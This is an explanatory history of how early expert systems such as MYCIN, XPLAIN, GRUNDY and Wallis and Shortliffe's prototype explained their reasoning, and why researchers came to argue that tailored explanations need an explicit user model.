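# User models and explanation in expert systems: why a system that explains its reasoning needs to know who is asking

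## Expert systems and how the first ones explained themselves

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field, such as the treatment of infections, by applying knowledge supplied by human experts, usually as if-then rules. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s. Some had an explanation facility, which answered questions about the program's reasoning. Users differed in what they already knew, so a specialist and a student might ask the same question and need different answers. By the late 1980s, a number of researchers had concluded that a program with varied users could explain itself well only if it held some information about the person asking, which they called a user model. The issue came up again with machine learning in the 2010s, and later with language models.

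The history begins with MYCIN, which physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University developed during the 1970s. MYCIN advised physicians on which drugs to give a patient with a bacterial infection, typically before the laboratory had identified the organism. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, its builders wrote that an expert system must solve hard problems at an expert's level, be understandable, and take in new knowledge easily. They had already promised in their first grant application, in October 1973, that the program would justify its recommendations.

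### Rules, goals and certainty factors

An expert system of this type has two main parts: a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. MYCIN's knowledge base grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. Rule 009 is a short one. Put plainly, it runs:

> IF the organism is gram-negative, and it is a coccus,
> THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

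Gram staining is a laboratory test that sorts most bacteria into two groups by how they take up a dye. A coccus is a round bacterium, and *Neisseria* is a genus that includes one of the main causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN stored the rule in the programming language LISP. Every rule combined parts from a library of only 60, and each part had an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English by filling in blanks.

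An inference engine can start from the known facts and draw whatever conclusions follow, a method called forward chaining. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining. It began with a goal, such as identifying an organism, and fetched every rule whose conclusion bore on that goal. To test one of these, Rule 009, MYCIN needed the organism's gram stain, so finding the gram stain became a subgoal, with rules of its own if there were any. When the rules could not establish a fact, MYCIN asked the physician, and if the physician did not know, it skipped the rule that needed the fact. Every question therefore came from a particular rule and a particular goal, which made the explanations possible.

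Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each fact, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The 0.8 in Rule 009 is the conclusion's factor when both conditions are certain. Otherwise, MYCIN multiplied 0.8 by the lower of the two conditions' factors. If the gram stain is certain (1.0) but the physician gives the round shape only 0.7, the rule yields 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for *Neisseria*. When several rules supported the same conclusion, a rule contributing *y* raised the existing factor *x* to *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so the total moved towards 1 but never passed it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues (a revised version of a 1977 paper), includes a consultation in which the factor for *E. coli* rose from 0.47 to 0.55 to 0.74 as three rules took effect in turn.

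These numbers are not probabilities, although their designers drew informally on probability theory. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later described the method's theoretical and practical limits and recommended belief networks, which are formally based on probability theory. The numbers also made explanations harder to interpret, because a factor in a causal rule could combine how likely a diagnosis was with how serious it would be to miss it.

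### WHY and HOW

A consultation had about fifty questions, and at any of them the physician could type WHY or HOW before answering. Scott and colleagues give an example in which, after fourteen questions, MYCIN is working on a bacterium labeled ORGANISM-1. Question 15 is whether the patient acquired the infection with this organism in a hospital.

When the physician types WHY, MYCIN first prints its interpretation of the question: why does it matter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital? It then prints the goal that the answer would serve, which is to determine the category of the organism, and the rule that connects the two, Rule 037. The first part of the rule lists the conditions already established, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The second part gives the condition still open and what would follow from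 it. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. Finally, MYCIN prints the rule's side conclusion, which is weak evidence (0.1) for another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The physician types WHY again, and this time MYCIN interprets it as a question about the goal it has just named, determining the category. The category is needed to determine the organism's identity using Rule 003. MYCIN has already established that the sample came from a sterile source. Under the rule, if the organism agrees with at least one member of its category in "air conformation", there is strong evidence (0.9) that each matching member is the organism's identity.

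HOW goes in the opposite direction. MYCIN numbers each line of its printed answers, and the physician types HOW 1.3 to find out how it established that the organism is facultative. It used rule 027, which gave a factor of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen). The physician then types HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, and MYCIN prints "You said so" and refers to question 11.

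All four answers come out of a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. MYCIN built it up as the consultation went along. Each node is a goal, and with it MYCIN stored the question it had put to the user or the rules it had tried, whether each rule succeeded, and why any of them failed. When a rule called for a fact that MYCIN did not yet have, the new subgoal went into the tree below that rule. At question 15 the relevant part looks like this:

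- Goal: identity of ORGANISM-1 (Rule 009 failed; now trying Rule 003)
  - Goal: gram stain (from the user, question 11)
  - Goal: category (now trying Rule 037)
    - Goal: hospital-acquired or not (question 15)

WHY reads off the next goal up and the rule on the way to it. A second WHY climbs one step further, and enough of them reach the top of the tree. HOW looks down from a goal to the rules or the answer that settled it. The tree also holds the dead ends. Rule 009 fails here because the organism is a rod and the rule requires a coccus. (The published figure puts the failure at the rule's first condition, apparently a slip, since the organism is gram-negative.)

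Everything in the printed answer comes from the tree or the rules, and neither contains anything about the physician. Any two people who type WHY at question 15 of this consultation therefore get the same text, whether they have treated infections for thirty years or started medical school last month. Users could adjust the explanation only by asking again or stopping. MYCIN also had a separate question-answering module, which matched typed English against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. A puzzled user could ask it whether blood is a sterile site, but had to know what to ask.

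The origin of the commands partly explains this. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the MYCIN group, Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student and the program's main author, first added a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in LISP. The group then noticed that an English version would help justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis, who joined the project later, turned RULE into WHY and added the history tree and HOW. An explanation made by printing the rules that a system has used or is trying to use is usually called a rule trace. It began as a tool for the people who had written the rules and so needed the least explanation.

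### What physicians asked for

MYCIN's builders assumed that physicians would refuse advice they could not question. Teach and Shortliffe tested this and other assumptions in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) by surveying two groups. The first was physicians who had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, of whom 85 (90%) returned the questionnaire. The second was a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians, of whom 61 replied. Of the 146 physicians who responded, 46% had no computing experience. The respondents rated fifteen statements about what a consultation system should be able to do, on a five-point scale from −2 to +2.

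The physicians rated the ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions as most important, with a mean of 1.42, followed by being portable and available at any time, at 1.14. The demand that a system never make an error in planning treatment averaged −0.25, and that it never make a wrong diagnosis, −0.45. Judging by these ratings, the physicians would have preferred a fallible program that could explain its advice to an infallible one that could not. The 29 course registrants who were not physicians rated explanation even higher, at 1.78. When half of those who had attended filled in the questionnaire again after the course, they rated all the demands higher, with the overall mean rising from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance had not changed.

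The survey measured stated preferences, and most of the respondents had probably never used a system of this kind. More than half of the second group did not reply, and both groups were weighted towards academic medicine. Teach and Shortliffe wrote that they could not generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, but a page later they saw no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently. They also recommended that a system should preferably adapt its explanations to the user, for instance to the user's background knowledge, though none of the fifteen statements had mentioned this. The answers therefore support giving explanations, but the advice to tailor them (to change their content, form or wording to suit a particular user) is Teach and Shortliffe's own judgement.

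### Rules without reasons

The rule trace had two faults. MYCIN could not justify the rules it printed, because it had no record of why they were true, and it did not adapt the trace to the reader. Researchers worked on the missing justifications first.

The gap became clear when William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), Clancey reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student, since the rules solved cases well and read as English. His best-known example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight. A student who asks why gets the rule, and one who asks again moves up to the goal of choosing a drug, but no number of WHYs leads to the reason for the rule. The reason is that the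 drug binds in a young child's growing bones (chelation), which blackens the permanent teeth, an unwanted change in the body.

MYCIN gave correct advice without any of this. The steps in between are the same for every child, so a program gains nothing by working through them each time. Physicians often leave them out as well, and when Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of the same study, Clancey (1981) pointed out that an expert can break a rule in a hard case by reasoning about its justification. Someone who knows only the rule can just obey or ignore it, but a physician who knows about the harm to the teeth can weigh it against the danger of the infection.

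He called the missing causes support knowledge. Two other kinds of knowledge were missing from the rules or only implicit in them. Structural knowledge groups things under headings, such as common and unusual causes of meningitis. MYCIN's knowledge base didn't even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Strategic knowledge is the plan for what to look into first. Rule authors had reasons for the order of conditions within a rule, such as establishing that the infection is meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial, but MYCIN had no record of those reasons. The order of the rules followed no plan. For each goal, MYCIN tried the rules by number, and the numbers reflected the order in which people had entered them. For example, it took up alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543.

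William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the same problem in a program that didn't use MYCIN's kind of rules. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones. The program explained itself by translating its own code into English. When it asked for the level of calcium in the patient's blood and the physician typed "why?", it answered that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. The answer was accurate but didn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compared the program to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmer had used the reasons for each step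 to write the code, but the code could run without them.

His remedy was XPLAIN, a system in which a second program writes the advisor and keeps a record as it does so. The program starts from two stores of medical knowledge, the domain model and the domain principles. The domain model holds facts about causes. For example, high calcium makes parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker more likely to set the beat, which can bring on ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm disorder. Low potassium and too much digitalis have the same effect. The domain principles hold general know-how, and each consists of a goal, a rationale and a method. The goal of one principle is to anticipate a drug's toxicity. Its rationale is a pattern to look for in the domain model, in which a finding in the patient causes a danger that the drug also causes. Its method is to reduce the dose if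 the finding is present.

The program-writer matches the pattern against the model, finds high calcium and low potassium, and writes a step for each. It puts both steps under their goal in a tree called the refinement structure, and keeps dividing goals into smaller ones until it reaches operations the computer can carry out directly. If a physician later asks why the advisor needs the potassium level, XPLAIN uses this tree to answer. It explains that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium and excess digitalis disturb the heart in the same way, so the system reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks about calcium, the answer is shorter and refers back to potassium, because XPLAIN also keeps track of what it has already explained.

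Somebody had to write down the causes and principles before XPLAIN's program-writer could start. By 1981, XPLAIN had reproduced major portions of the old advisor. In the following years, Swartout and colleagues at the University of Southern California developed the approach into a general framework, Explainable Expert Systems. The framework stored definitions of terms, facts about a field and problem-solving methods separately, and its program-writer again recorded the design decisions that turned a general goal into particular steps.

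### Explanations without an asker

A system that stores the reasons behind its advice still has to select which ones to give. Clancey observed that the tetracycline chain can go on almost without limit, from how the drug binds and which ions take part to the theory of chemical bonds. He wrote that which steps to include depends on how deep an understanding is wanted and on what the student already knows, neither of which the program can get from its medical knowledge.

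A small program of his own shows the problem. It restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the story of an infection. For the rule linking alcoholism to meningitis from the bacterium *Diplococcus*, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and weakens the patient's resistance. This gives a real reason and is far better than the bare rule, but it works only for a reader who already knows that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and that it travels through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain. A physician fills in those steps without noticing, while a first-year student may well be stuck. The program has no way to determine which of them is reading.

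Similar cases turned up elsewhere. In 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the old digitalis program and ask questions aloud, which he answered. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, and others asked for justifications, which XPLAIN later provided. Some questions came from confusion over terms. When the program asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, one user could not tell whether "stable" included function that was abnormal but steady. Swartout set questions like this aside. At Stanford, the MYCIN group spent part of 1979 and 1980 reviewing MYCIN's inadequate answers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces many of them to missing support knowledge, as Clancey had, and others to misread questions. The group found that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, the state of the case and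 the earlier conversation, but MYCIN always treated WHY as a request for the rule and the goal.

In 1980 Jerry Wallis, of the same group, began building a prototype that adapted its explanations to the user's level of expertise. By 1988 Robert Kass and Tim Finin of the University of Pennsylvania were arguing that good explanations require a user model.

### What a user model is

Many later writers adopted Wolfgang Wahlster and Alfred Kobsa's definition of a user model. In the 1989 wording that Schreck (2003) quotes in *User Modeling*, a user model is a knowledge source in a natural-language dialogue system that contains "explicit assumptions on all aspects of the user" that may affect how the system conducts the dialogue. The system must be able to separate these assumptions from the rest of its knowledge. Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*,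 used a slightly altered version that covers any interactive system.

The requirement of separability means that a system can use information about its user without having a user model. Wahlster, in *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* (1988), imagines a company database that lists an employee named Jones with a bonus of 40. When Jones asks, "What is my bonus?", the system replies "40". It treats Jones's record like any other row in the table, so Wahlster does not call this a user model. By the same reasoning, MYCIN's patient records would not have become a user model if a physician had consulted the program about their own infection.

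A user model in this sense is explicit, meaning that its assumptions are written down where the system can consult and revise them. Kass and Finin, in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (1988), contrast it with an implicit user model, which consists of whatever the designers assumed about users while building the system. Every program has an implicit model. Kass and Finin note that even a FORTRAN compiler does, since its designers had some programmer in mind. MYCIN's implicit user was a physician who already knew most of the medicine and needed only a reminder of the relevant rule. This assumption was accurate enough for many physicians but wrong for students. Because it was spread through the design and recorded nowhere, MYCIN could not change it from one user to the next.

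Explicit models differ in whom they describe. A generic model treats all users alike. An individual model describes one person, so a system with many users has to build and store many of them. A stereotype is a compromise between the two, a ready-made model of a class of people, such as novices. The system applies it when it receives a certain piece of information, called a trigger. If a user of a medical system mentioned being in the first year of medical school, the system could make a whole set of assumptions, such as that the user knows basic anatomy but not drug doses. It keeps each assumption until it gets information about this user that overrides it. Stereotypes let the system assume a lot from very little evidence, but some of the assumptions will be false for any given student.

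An overlay model represents what the user knows by marking each item in the system's own knowledge base as known or unknown to that person. For MYCIN, it might record that a physician knows Rule 037 but not Rule 003. Overlays are easy to build and can work well, but they assume that what a user knows is a subset of what the system holds, which Kass and Finin call "quite wrong". People organise their knowledge differently from the program, and they believe things that are not in it. An overlay cannot record, for example, a student's belief that tetracycline is kept from children because it damages the kidneys. Perturbation models deal with this by letting the user's beliefs differ from the system's at particular points.

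An overlay is also limited by the knowledge base beneath it. An overlay on MYCIN could show that a student had not met the tetracycline rule. But if the student knew the rule and had never heard what the drug does to teeth, the overlay could not show that gap, because MYCIN's knowledge base had no entry for the effect on teeth.

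## Early systems that adjusted explanations to the user, 1979–1985

GRUNDY, which Elaine Rich built in the late 1970s, was one of the first programs to keep a separate model of each user. It recommended novels rather than giving expert advice of MYCIN's kind. A new user typed a few words of self-description, which triggered GRUNDY's stereotypes. *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) gives the example of a user whom the program placed under WOMAN (because of her first name), FEMINIST and INTELLECTUAL. Each stereotype supplied guesses about her tastes, each with a confidence rating of up to 1,000. FEMINIST predicted liberal politics with a rating of 700. INTELLECTUAL also predicted liberal politics, so the rating in her own model rose to 910. GRUNDY also stored the source of each guess, which helped it settle conflicts between stereotypes.

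GRUNDY then looked for a book that fitted its model of the user. If the user had not read the book, GRUNDY tailored its description in a simple way, using the model to choose which of the book's features to mention. Two people offered the same novel might therefore hear different things about it.

Rich tested the models by mixing in suggestions that GRUNDY picked at random. Users rated 72% of the model-based suggestions as good, compared with 47% of the random ones. Random choice is a weak baseline, and users often judged books they had not read from a few facts about them. Still, the stereotypes improved the suggestions, even though they came only from Rich's intuitions about readers. GRUNDY could also correct the stereotypes. Its MAN stereotype began with a taste for fast plots and thrills, but the men who used the program were all university faculty and graduate students, and the stereotype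 gradually shifted towards philosophy.

Rich classified user models along three dimensions. A system may keep one model of a typical user or a separate model of each user. The designer or the user may specify a model's contents, or the system may infer them from the user's behaviour. A model may cover lasting traits, such as expertise, or short-term facts, such as the problem the user is working on. GRUNDY's models were individual, inferred and long-term. The explanation programs of the next few years also modelled lasting traits of individuals, especially how much a person knew, but they mostly relied on someone to supply the information.

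### Leaving out what the user knows

The simplest way to use such information is to delete the parts of an explanation that the user doesn't need, as J. L. Weiner's BLAH (1980) did. According to Gilbert's *Explanation and dialogue* (1989), BLAH kept two views of its knowledge base. The user's view held the facts and deductions that the program treated as already known to the user, and the system's view held those available only to the system. BLAH started from a record of its reasoning, much like MYCIN's, and removed every item that appeared in the user's view. When explaining to a pharmacologist why tetracycline is withheld from young children, such a program could omit the drug's binding in growing bone and start with its effect on the teeth.

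After pruning, BLAH rearranged what was left, for instance by breaking a complicated explanation into several smaller ones with linking phrases, and a text generator turned the result into English. The rules for rearranging came from studies of how people explain decisions and plans to one another. Wallis and Shortliffe report in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that BLAH copied people's habit of giving the differences between alternatives before the similarities. Users could ask why the system preferred one recommendation to another, and BLAH could sum up a whole chain of reasoning in one statement, whereas MYCIN usually printed a single rule.

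The program rearranged explanations the same way for everyone, and only the pruning depended on who was asking. If the program wrongly assumed that a student knew a step, it deleted the step the student was missing, and nothing in the finished text showed that a step had been removed.

GUIDON, Clancey's tutoring program, rated the student's knowledge on a coarser, four-level scale: beginner, advanced, practitioner and expert. Its teaching methods were written as rules, separate from MYCIN's medical rules. Wallis and Shortliffe credit the teaching rules and the four levels together with helping students learn efficiently from MYCIN's knowledge base, but they give no measurements. GUIDON also kept a more detailed record of the student. Kass (1987), in *Implicit Acquisition of User Models in Cooperative Advisory Systems*, lists it among the overlay models.

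Swartout's XPLAIN recorded which class of user was likely to be interested in each piece of the advisor's code, and used this to choose what to include in an explanation. This method handles differences of role, such as between a physician and a programmer, better than differences in knowledge between two physicians.

### Choosing steps by complexity and importance

Jerry Wallis's prototype at Stanford had a more exact procedure for adjusting explanations to the user. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) is the earliest full account of it. Like XPLAIN, the prototype stored causes, because a program cannot vary the depth of an explanation if it has only one level of detail.

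The prototype held its medical knowledge as a network of concepts linked by rules. Whoever entered a concept scored it for complexity, or how advanced it was, and for importance, or how much it mattered to the line of reasoning. The two scores can differ widely. A biochemical detail, for example, may be hard to understand but irrelevant to most questions.

The model of the user was just as compact. EXPERTISE was a number from 1 to 10, where 10 meant an expert, and the user typed it in. DETAIL was the highest complexity that the user wanted to hear about. By default, the program set it to EXPERTISE plus 2, and each request for more detail raised it by another 2. When the user asked how one thing caused another, the program took the chain of concepts between them and applied these rules:

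1. Mention the two ends of the chain, whatever their scores.
2. Mention any concept whose complexity lies between EXPERTISE and DETAIL, including the limits themselves.
3. Mention any concept whose importance is at least EXPERTISE plus 2, even if its complexity is outside the range.
4. Leave out all other concepts, and join those on either side of each gap with a broader statement.

The lower limit removes what the user probably finds obvious, and the upper limit removes what would probably be too hard. If A causes B and B causes C, and B falls outside the range, the program prints that A causes C. The explanation stays connected, although the direct link from A to C is not in the knowledge base.

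Wallis and Shortliffe's main example is the question of how hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones. In hyperparathyroidism, overactive glands in the neck release too much of a hormone that controls calcium. The hormone raises the level of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule inside cells, which stimulates osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. The bone releases calcium into the blood (hypercalcemia), more calcium passes into the urine, and stones form. The table gives the published scores and, for three settings, the reason the program includes each concept. A dash means the program leaves the concept out.

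| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | end of chain | end of chain | end of chain |
| Elevated cyclic AMP | 9 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Increased osteoclast activity | 8 | 1 | – | – | in range |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | in range | in range |
| Hypercalcemia | 3 | 8 | in range | in range | importance |
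| Increased urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | – | in range | in range |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | end of chain | end of chain | end of chain |

For a user with expertise 3, the complexity range is 3 to 5. Of the six concepts in the middle of the chain, only hypercalcemia, with a complexity of 3, falls within it. The answer is therefore that hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcemia, which causes the stones. The system omits the concept of calcium-based stones because, with a complexity of 2, it is too simple to be worth mentioning.

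If the same user asks for more detail, the range widens to 3–7. It now includes bone breakdown (6) and urinary calcium (7), and the answer grows to four steps. Osteoclasts and cyclic AMP are still too complex.

For a user with expertise 6, the range is 6–8. The explanation now includes osteoclast activity, at 8, along with bone breakdown and urinary calcium. Hypercalcemia, at 3, is well below the range, so the program would leave it out under the second rule alone. But its importance of 8 is exactly two points above the user's expertise, so the program includes it under the third rule. Otherwise, the explanation would go from bone breakdown to calcium in the urine without mentioning calcium in the blood.

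Chains with branches work in a similar way. One published dialogue concerns a patient with high blood calcium who has been on bed rest for a long time and may have cancer. The first answer names immobilisation and malignancy as the likely causes. When the user asks for more detail, the system explains that both break down bone, immobilisation through the osteoclasts and cancer by invading the bone directly.

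The rules give stranger results at the ends of the scale, which the published dialogues do not cover. A user at expertise 9 who asked about the kidney stones would have a range of 9–11. Cyclic AMP is the only concept in that range, and no importance score reaches 11, so the program would explain that hyperparathyroidism raises cyclic AMP and that cyclic AMP causes kidney stones, without mentioning calcium. Asking for more detail would raise only the upper limit, so the user would have to claim less expertise to get an explanation that includes calcium.

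For beginners, however, the third rule overrides the limit meant to protect them from difficult material. At expertise 1, it requires every concept with an importance of 3 or more. This brings in bone breakdown and urinary calcium, with complexities of 6 and 7, as well as calcium-based stones. A complete novice would get five steps, while someone at expertise 3 gets two. The rule works well at expertise 6, where it keeps a key idea that the range would have dropped.

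### Simple concepts joined by a complicated rule

A user may understand two concepts, such as jaundice and red blood cells, but not how one leads to the other. So Wallis and Shortliffe gave each rule a complexity score as well. The system's builder writes a short passage about the mechanism linking two concepts, and when the program mentions both, it includes the passage only if the rule between them is too complex for the user. The builder could instead break the mechanism into further concepts with their own scores, but must stop when the finer steps are unknown or of little use.

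Their example comes from pregnancy. When a fetus's red blood cells break down (hemolysis), they produce extra bilirubin, a yellow pigment that physicians can measure in the fluid around the fetus. The user asks why a high bilirubin level implies hemolysis. The program first prints the stored passage, which explains that bilirubin compounds enter the fetal circulation and then reach a balance between the blood plasma and the surrounding fluid. It adds that hemolysis almost always raises bilirubin, but that inferring hemolysis from high bilirubin is less certain, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test.

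The program put together the second part itself. Its rules distinguished between inferring an effect from a cause and inferring a cause from an effect. To explain an inference of the second kind, the program searched the network for other causes of the same finding. MYCIN would have printed the rule and its certainty factor, leaving the physician to work out why the factor was less than 1.

The kidney-stone answers show less of their uncertainty. Each link in that chain has a certainty factor, and the one from urinary calcium to calcium-based stones is only 0.5. Multiplying the seven factors, as MYCIN does, gives about 0.22. The two-step answer for a user at expertise 3 leaves out the weak link and gives hypercalcemia as the cause of the stones without qualification. A shorter explanation is easier to follow, but here it also makes the reasoning look more certain than it is.

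The stored passage is also limited because its wording is fixed. The program shows it when a rule is too hard for the user, but cannot simplify it if the user does not know the builder's vocabulary.

### Finding out what the user knows

All of this depends on the number that the user types in. MYCIN already had a similar setting. A physician could put a number after WHY, and MYCIN would combine several rules into one higher-level explanation. In a footnote, Wallis and Shortliffe say that the feature was "seldom used", which they attribute to users having to specify the level themselves. They add that it would be better if the system could tell when a summary was appropriate.

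The remark is an informal observation, without counts, from people who knew the program well. Some physicians may have wanted summaries but not known about the option or which number to choose. Others may have been content with the single rule. The footnote therefore can't establish that physicians would have welcomed automatic summaries. It still gives reason for caution about any design that depends on users to adjust it, including the prototype, which relied on users to set their own EXPERTISE and ask for more detail.

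People may also misjudge their own expertise when they rate themselves. Rich called a program that asks users for their level of expertise a trivial case of automatic user modelling, and cited psychological research that people are unreliable sources of information about themselves. This is especially clear with students, who don't always know what they don't know and are even less aware of what they have misunderstood. Self-rating lasted nonetheless. In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, Lacave and Diez (2004) wrote that an expert system should in theory classify its users automatically, but that in practice users generally had to place themselves on a scale at the start.

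In 1985 Derek Sleeman, also at Stanford, tried UMFE (User Modelling Front-End), a program that stood between an expert system and its user. UMFE took the expert system's answer and asked the user about particular concepts, instead of asking for a single rating of expertise. It then used rules supplied by the designer to infer which other concepts the user knew. For the kidney-stone chain, such a rule might be that anyone who knows how cyclic AMP affects osteoclasts also knows what hypercalcemia is. UMFE used the resulting overlay model to put the answer in terms of concepts the user was likely to understand.

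Kok's *A review and synthesis of user modelling in intelligent systems* (1991) described UMFE as a "simple first approach" to choosing suitable terms. UMFE's inferences reduced the number of questions it had to ask but did not eliminate them, and people seeking advice do not want to be tested first. Kass, drawing on earlier work on tutoring programs, adds that a student with little knowledge of a subject may not know enough to answer direct questions about it correctly. Indirect questions avoid this problem, but a system can soon need to ask too many of them. Kass proposed inferring what users know from their side of the conversation.

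In a 1985 conference abstract, *The Inference and Use of Student (User) Models*, Sleeman, Hirsh and Kim wrote that all the current techniques in effect determined whether a person's behaviour fell within a set of predefined models. UMFE shared this limit with other overlay models. The three researchers were looking for ways to model people whose behaviour was highly original.

### What one number leaves out

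Wallis and Shortliffe knew that their user model was minimal. They suggested rating a user's knowledge separately for different parts of medicine and updating the ratings as the program answered questions. If a user asked about something the program had assumed they knew, the program should correct its model before replying. They set most of this aside to concentrate on fitting an explanation to a given level. Lacave and Diez class the prototype as non-adaptive because it did not revise its user model as it ran.

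A single rating can misrepresent what a specialist knows. A cardiologist may know far more than a general practitioner about the heart but no more about the parathyroid glands, so any number the cardiologist enters will be wrong for one of the two subjects. Kass makes the same objection to programs that sort people into levels from novice to expert. A newcomer to the UNIX operating system might be curious about pipes, which pass the output of one command to another, and learn a lot about them. The program would then classify this beginner as an intermediate user or an expert.

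Rich had begun to separate kinds of expertise in a help program for Scribe, a document-formatting system. The program rated every concept twice, once for the knowledge of Scribe it required and once for general experience with computers. A programmer who had never used Scribe could follow an explanation in terms of block structure, a standard idea in programming, while a typist who knew Scribe better might not. The ratings were still crude, and Rich conceded that the method assumed people learn about a system in a fixed order, an assumption that was "almost certainly unjustified", though not completely wrong. A full list of what each person knew would be more accurate but would take a lot of work to build and a lot of space to store, and Rich thought the ratings would often be good enough for occasional questions to a help program.

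The concept scores raise similar difficulties, because someone has to assign each concept's complexity and importance by hand, and small differences change the results. If the builder had given hypercalcemia an importance of 7, the answer at expertise 6 would have omitted it. Importance also varies with the question, which a fixed score cannot reflect. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that the same level of biochemical detail may be unimportant for understanding hormonal disorders but essential for understanding diseases in which the body cannot store or use glycogen properly. They hoped that later programs would calculate the scores from the network's structure and use linguistic or psychological methods to determine why a user had asked.

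The published dialogues show that the prototype followed its rules, but Wallis and Shortliffe report no trial with physicians or students to test whether its choices suited them. The program also had no English interface, so users had to enter their questions in a restricted format.

In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) observed that tailoring an explanation could mean anything from removing unnecessary detail to building a comprehensive model of the user's beliefs. BLAH and the Stanford prototype were close to the first. They varied how many steps a person saw, but drew those steps from the same chain of causes for everybody. This approach assumes that an explanation for a novice is an expert's explanation with some parts removed and others added, but research on encyclopedias in the mid-1980s found that texts for novices and experts gave different kinds of description.

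## TAILOR: different kinds of description for novices and experts, 1985–1988

Most of the early programs adjusted an explanation to how much the user knew, but McKeown, Wish and Matthews (1985), in *Tailoring Explanations for the User*, adjusted it to the user's goal. They were building ADVISOR, a system that helped computer science students choose courses. In their main example, a student asks, "Should I take both discrete math and data structures this semester?" The answer is yes whatever the student's goal, but the reasons differ. ADVISOR tells a student who wants to finish the requirements that every later computer science course requires data structures, and that students must take discrete math alongside it. It tells a student who wants to study AI that taking data structures now makes it possible to take the introductory AI course next semester.

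ADVISOR's knowledge base placed the same courses in several overlapping hierarchies, one for each point of view, such as the degree requirements or the usual order of study. Once the system had chosen a goal, it would pass its rules only the facts from the matching hierarchy. Different goals would therefore trigger different rules, so even a plain rule trace would show different reasons.

The system inferred the student's goal from their questions. A student who asks whether the course on natural language runs next semester could be concentrating on AI or filling up electives. If the student then asks who teaches artificial intelligence, the lowest plan that covers both questions is concentrating on AI. A second question about operating systems would have pointed to electives. Because such guesses can be wrong, McKeown and colleagues graded each goal as definite, likely or plausible, and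 planned to give a neutral explanation when it was only plausible. Much of this was still a design in 1985. The system could answer factual questions and say whether a student was allowed to take a course, but "should" questions were only partly working, and the explanations quoted above were hypothetical.

### Encyclopedias for adults and children

McKeown also co-supervised Cécile Paris, a doctoral student at Columbia University, who kept the goal fixed and varied the reader's knowledge. Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype had assumed that experts and novices need different amounts of detail. Paris asked whether descriptions for the two groups should differ in other ways too, and studied how people write for different readers to find out. She reported her first results in 1985 in *Description Strategies for Naive and Expert Users*.

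For the full study, reported in *The Use of Explicit User Models in Text Generation*, Paris (1987) compared two groups of texts about devices. The first group, for knowledgeable readers, came from *Collier's Encyclopedia*, the *Encyclopedia Britannica* and a Chevrolet manual for professional mechanics. The second came from three junior encyclopedias, several high school textbooks and a car manual for novices. She took about fifteen descriptions from each encyclopedia and textbook and a few from the manuals, choosing the same devices across sources where she could. Encyclopedias suited her purpose because people consult the same entry for many reasons, so the writer cannot have fitted it to one reader's goal.

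Paris split each text into clauses and labelled each clause by its function, using categories that linguists call rhetorical predicates. A constituency clause names an object's parts, an attributive clause gives a property, and a cause-effect clause links two events. The mechanics' manual and most of the adult entries described an object's parts and their properties. The texts for children and novices explained how the object works, event by event.

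The entries on the telephone show the contrast. *Collier's* begins with the parts, a receiver and a transmitter in a single plastic housing, and then describes each in turn. The transmitter has a diaphragm, a thin disc that vibrates when sound strikes it. According to the entry, the disc is clamped at its edges to improve the response to high frequencies, and it connects to a cavity and an air chamber. The receiver's parts include a ring-shaped magnet around a coil.

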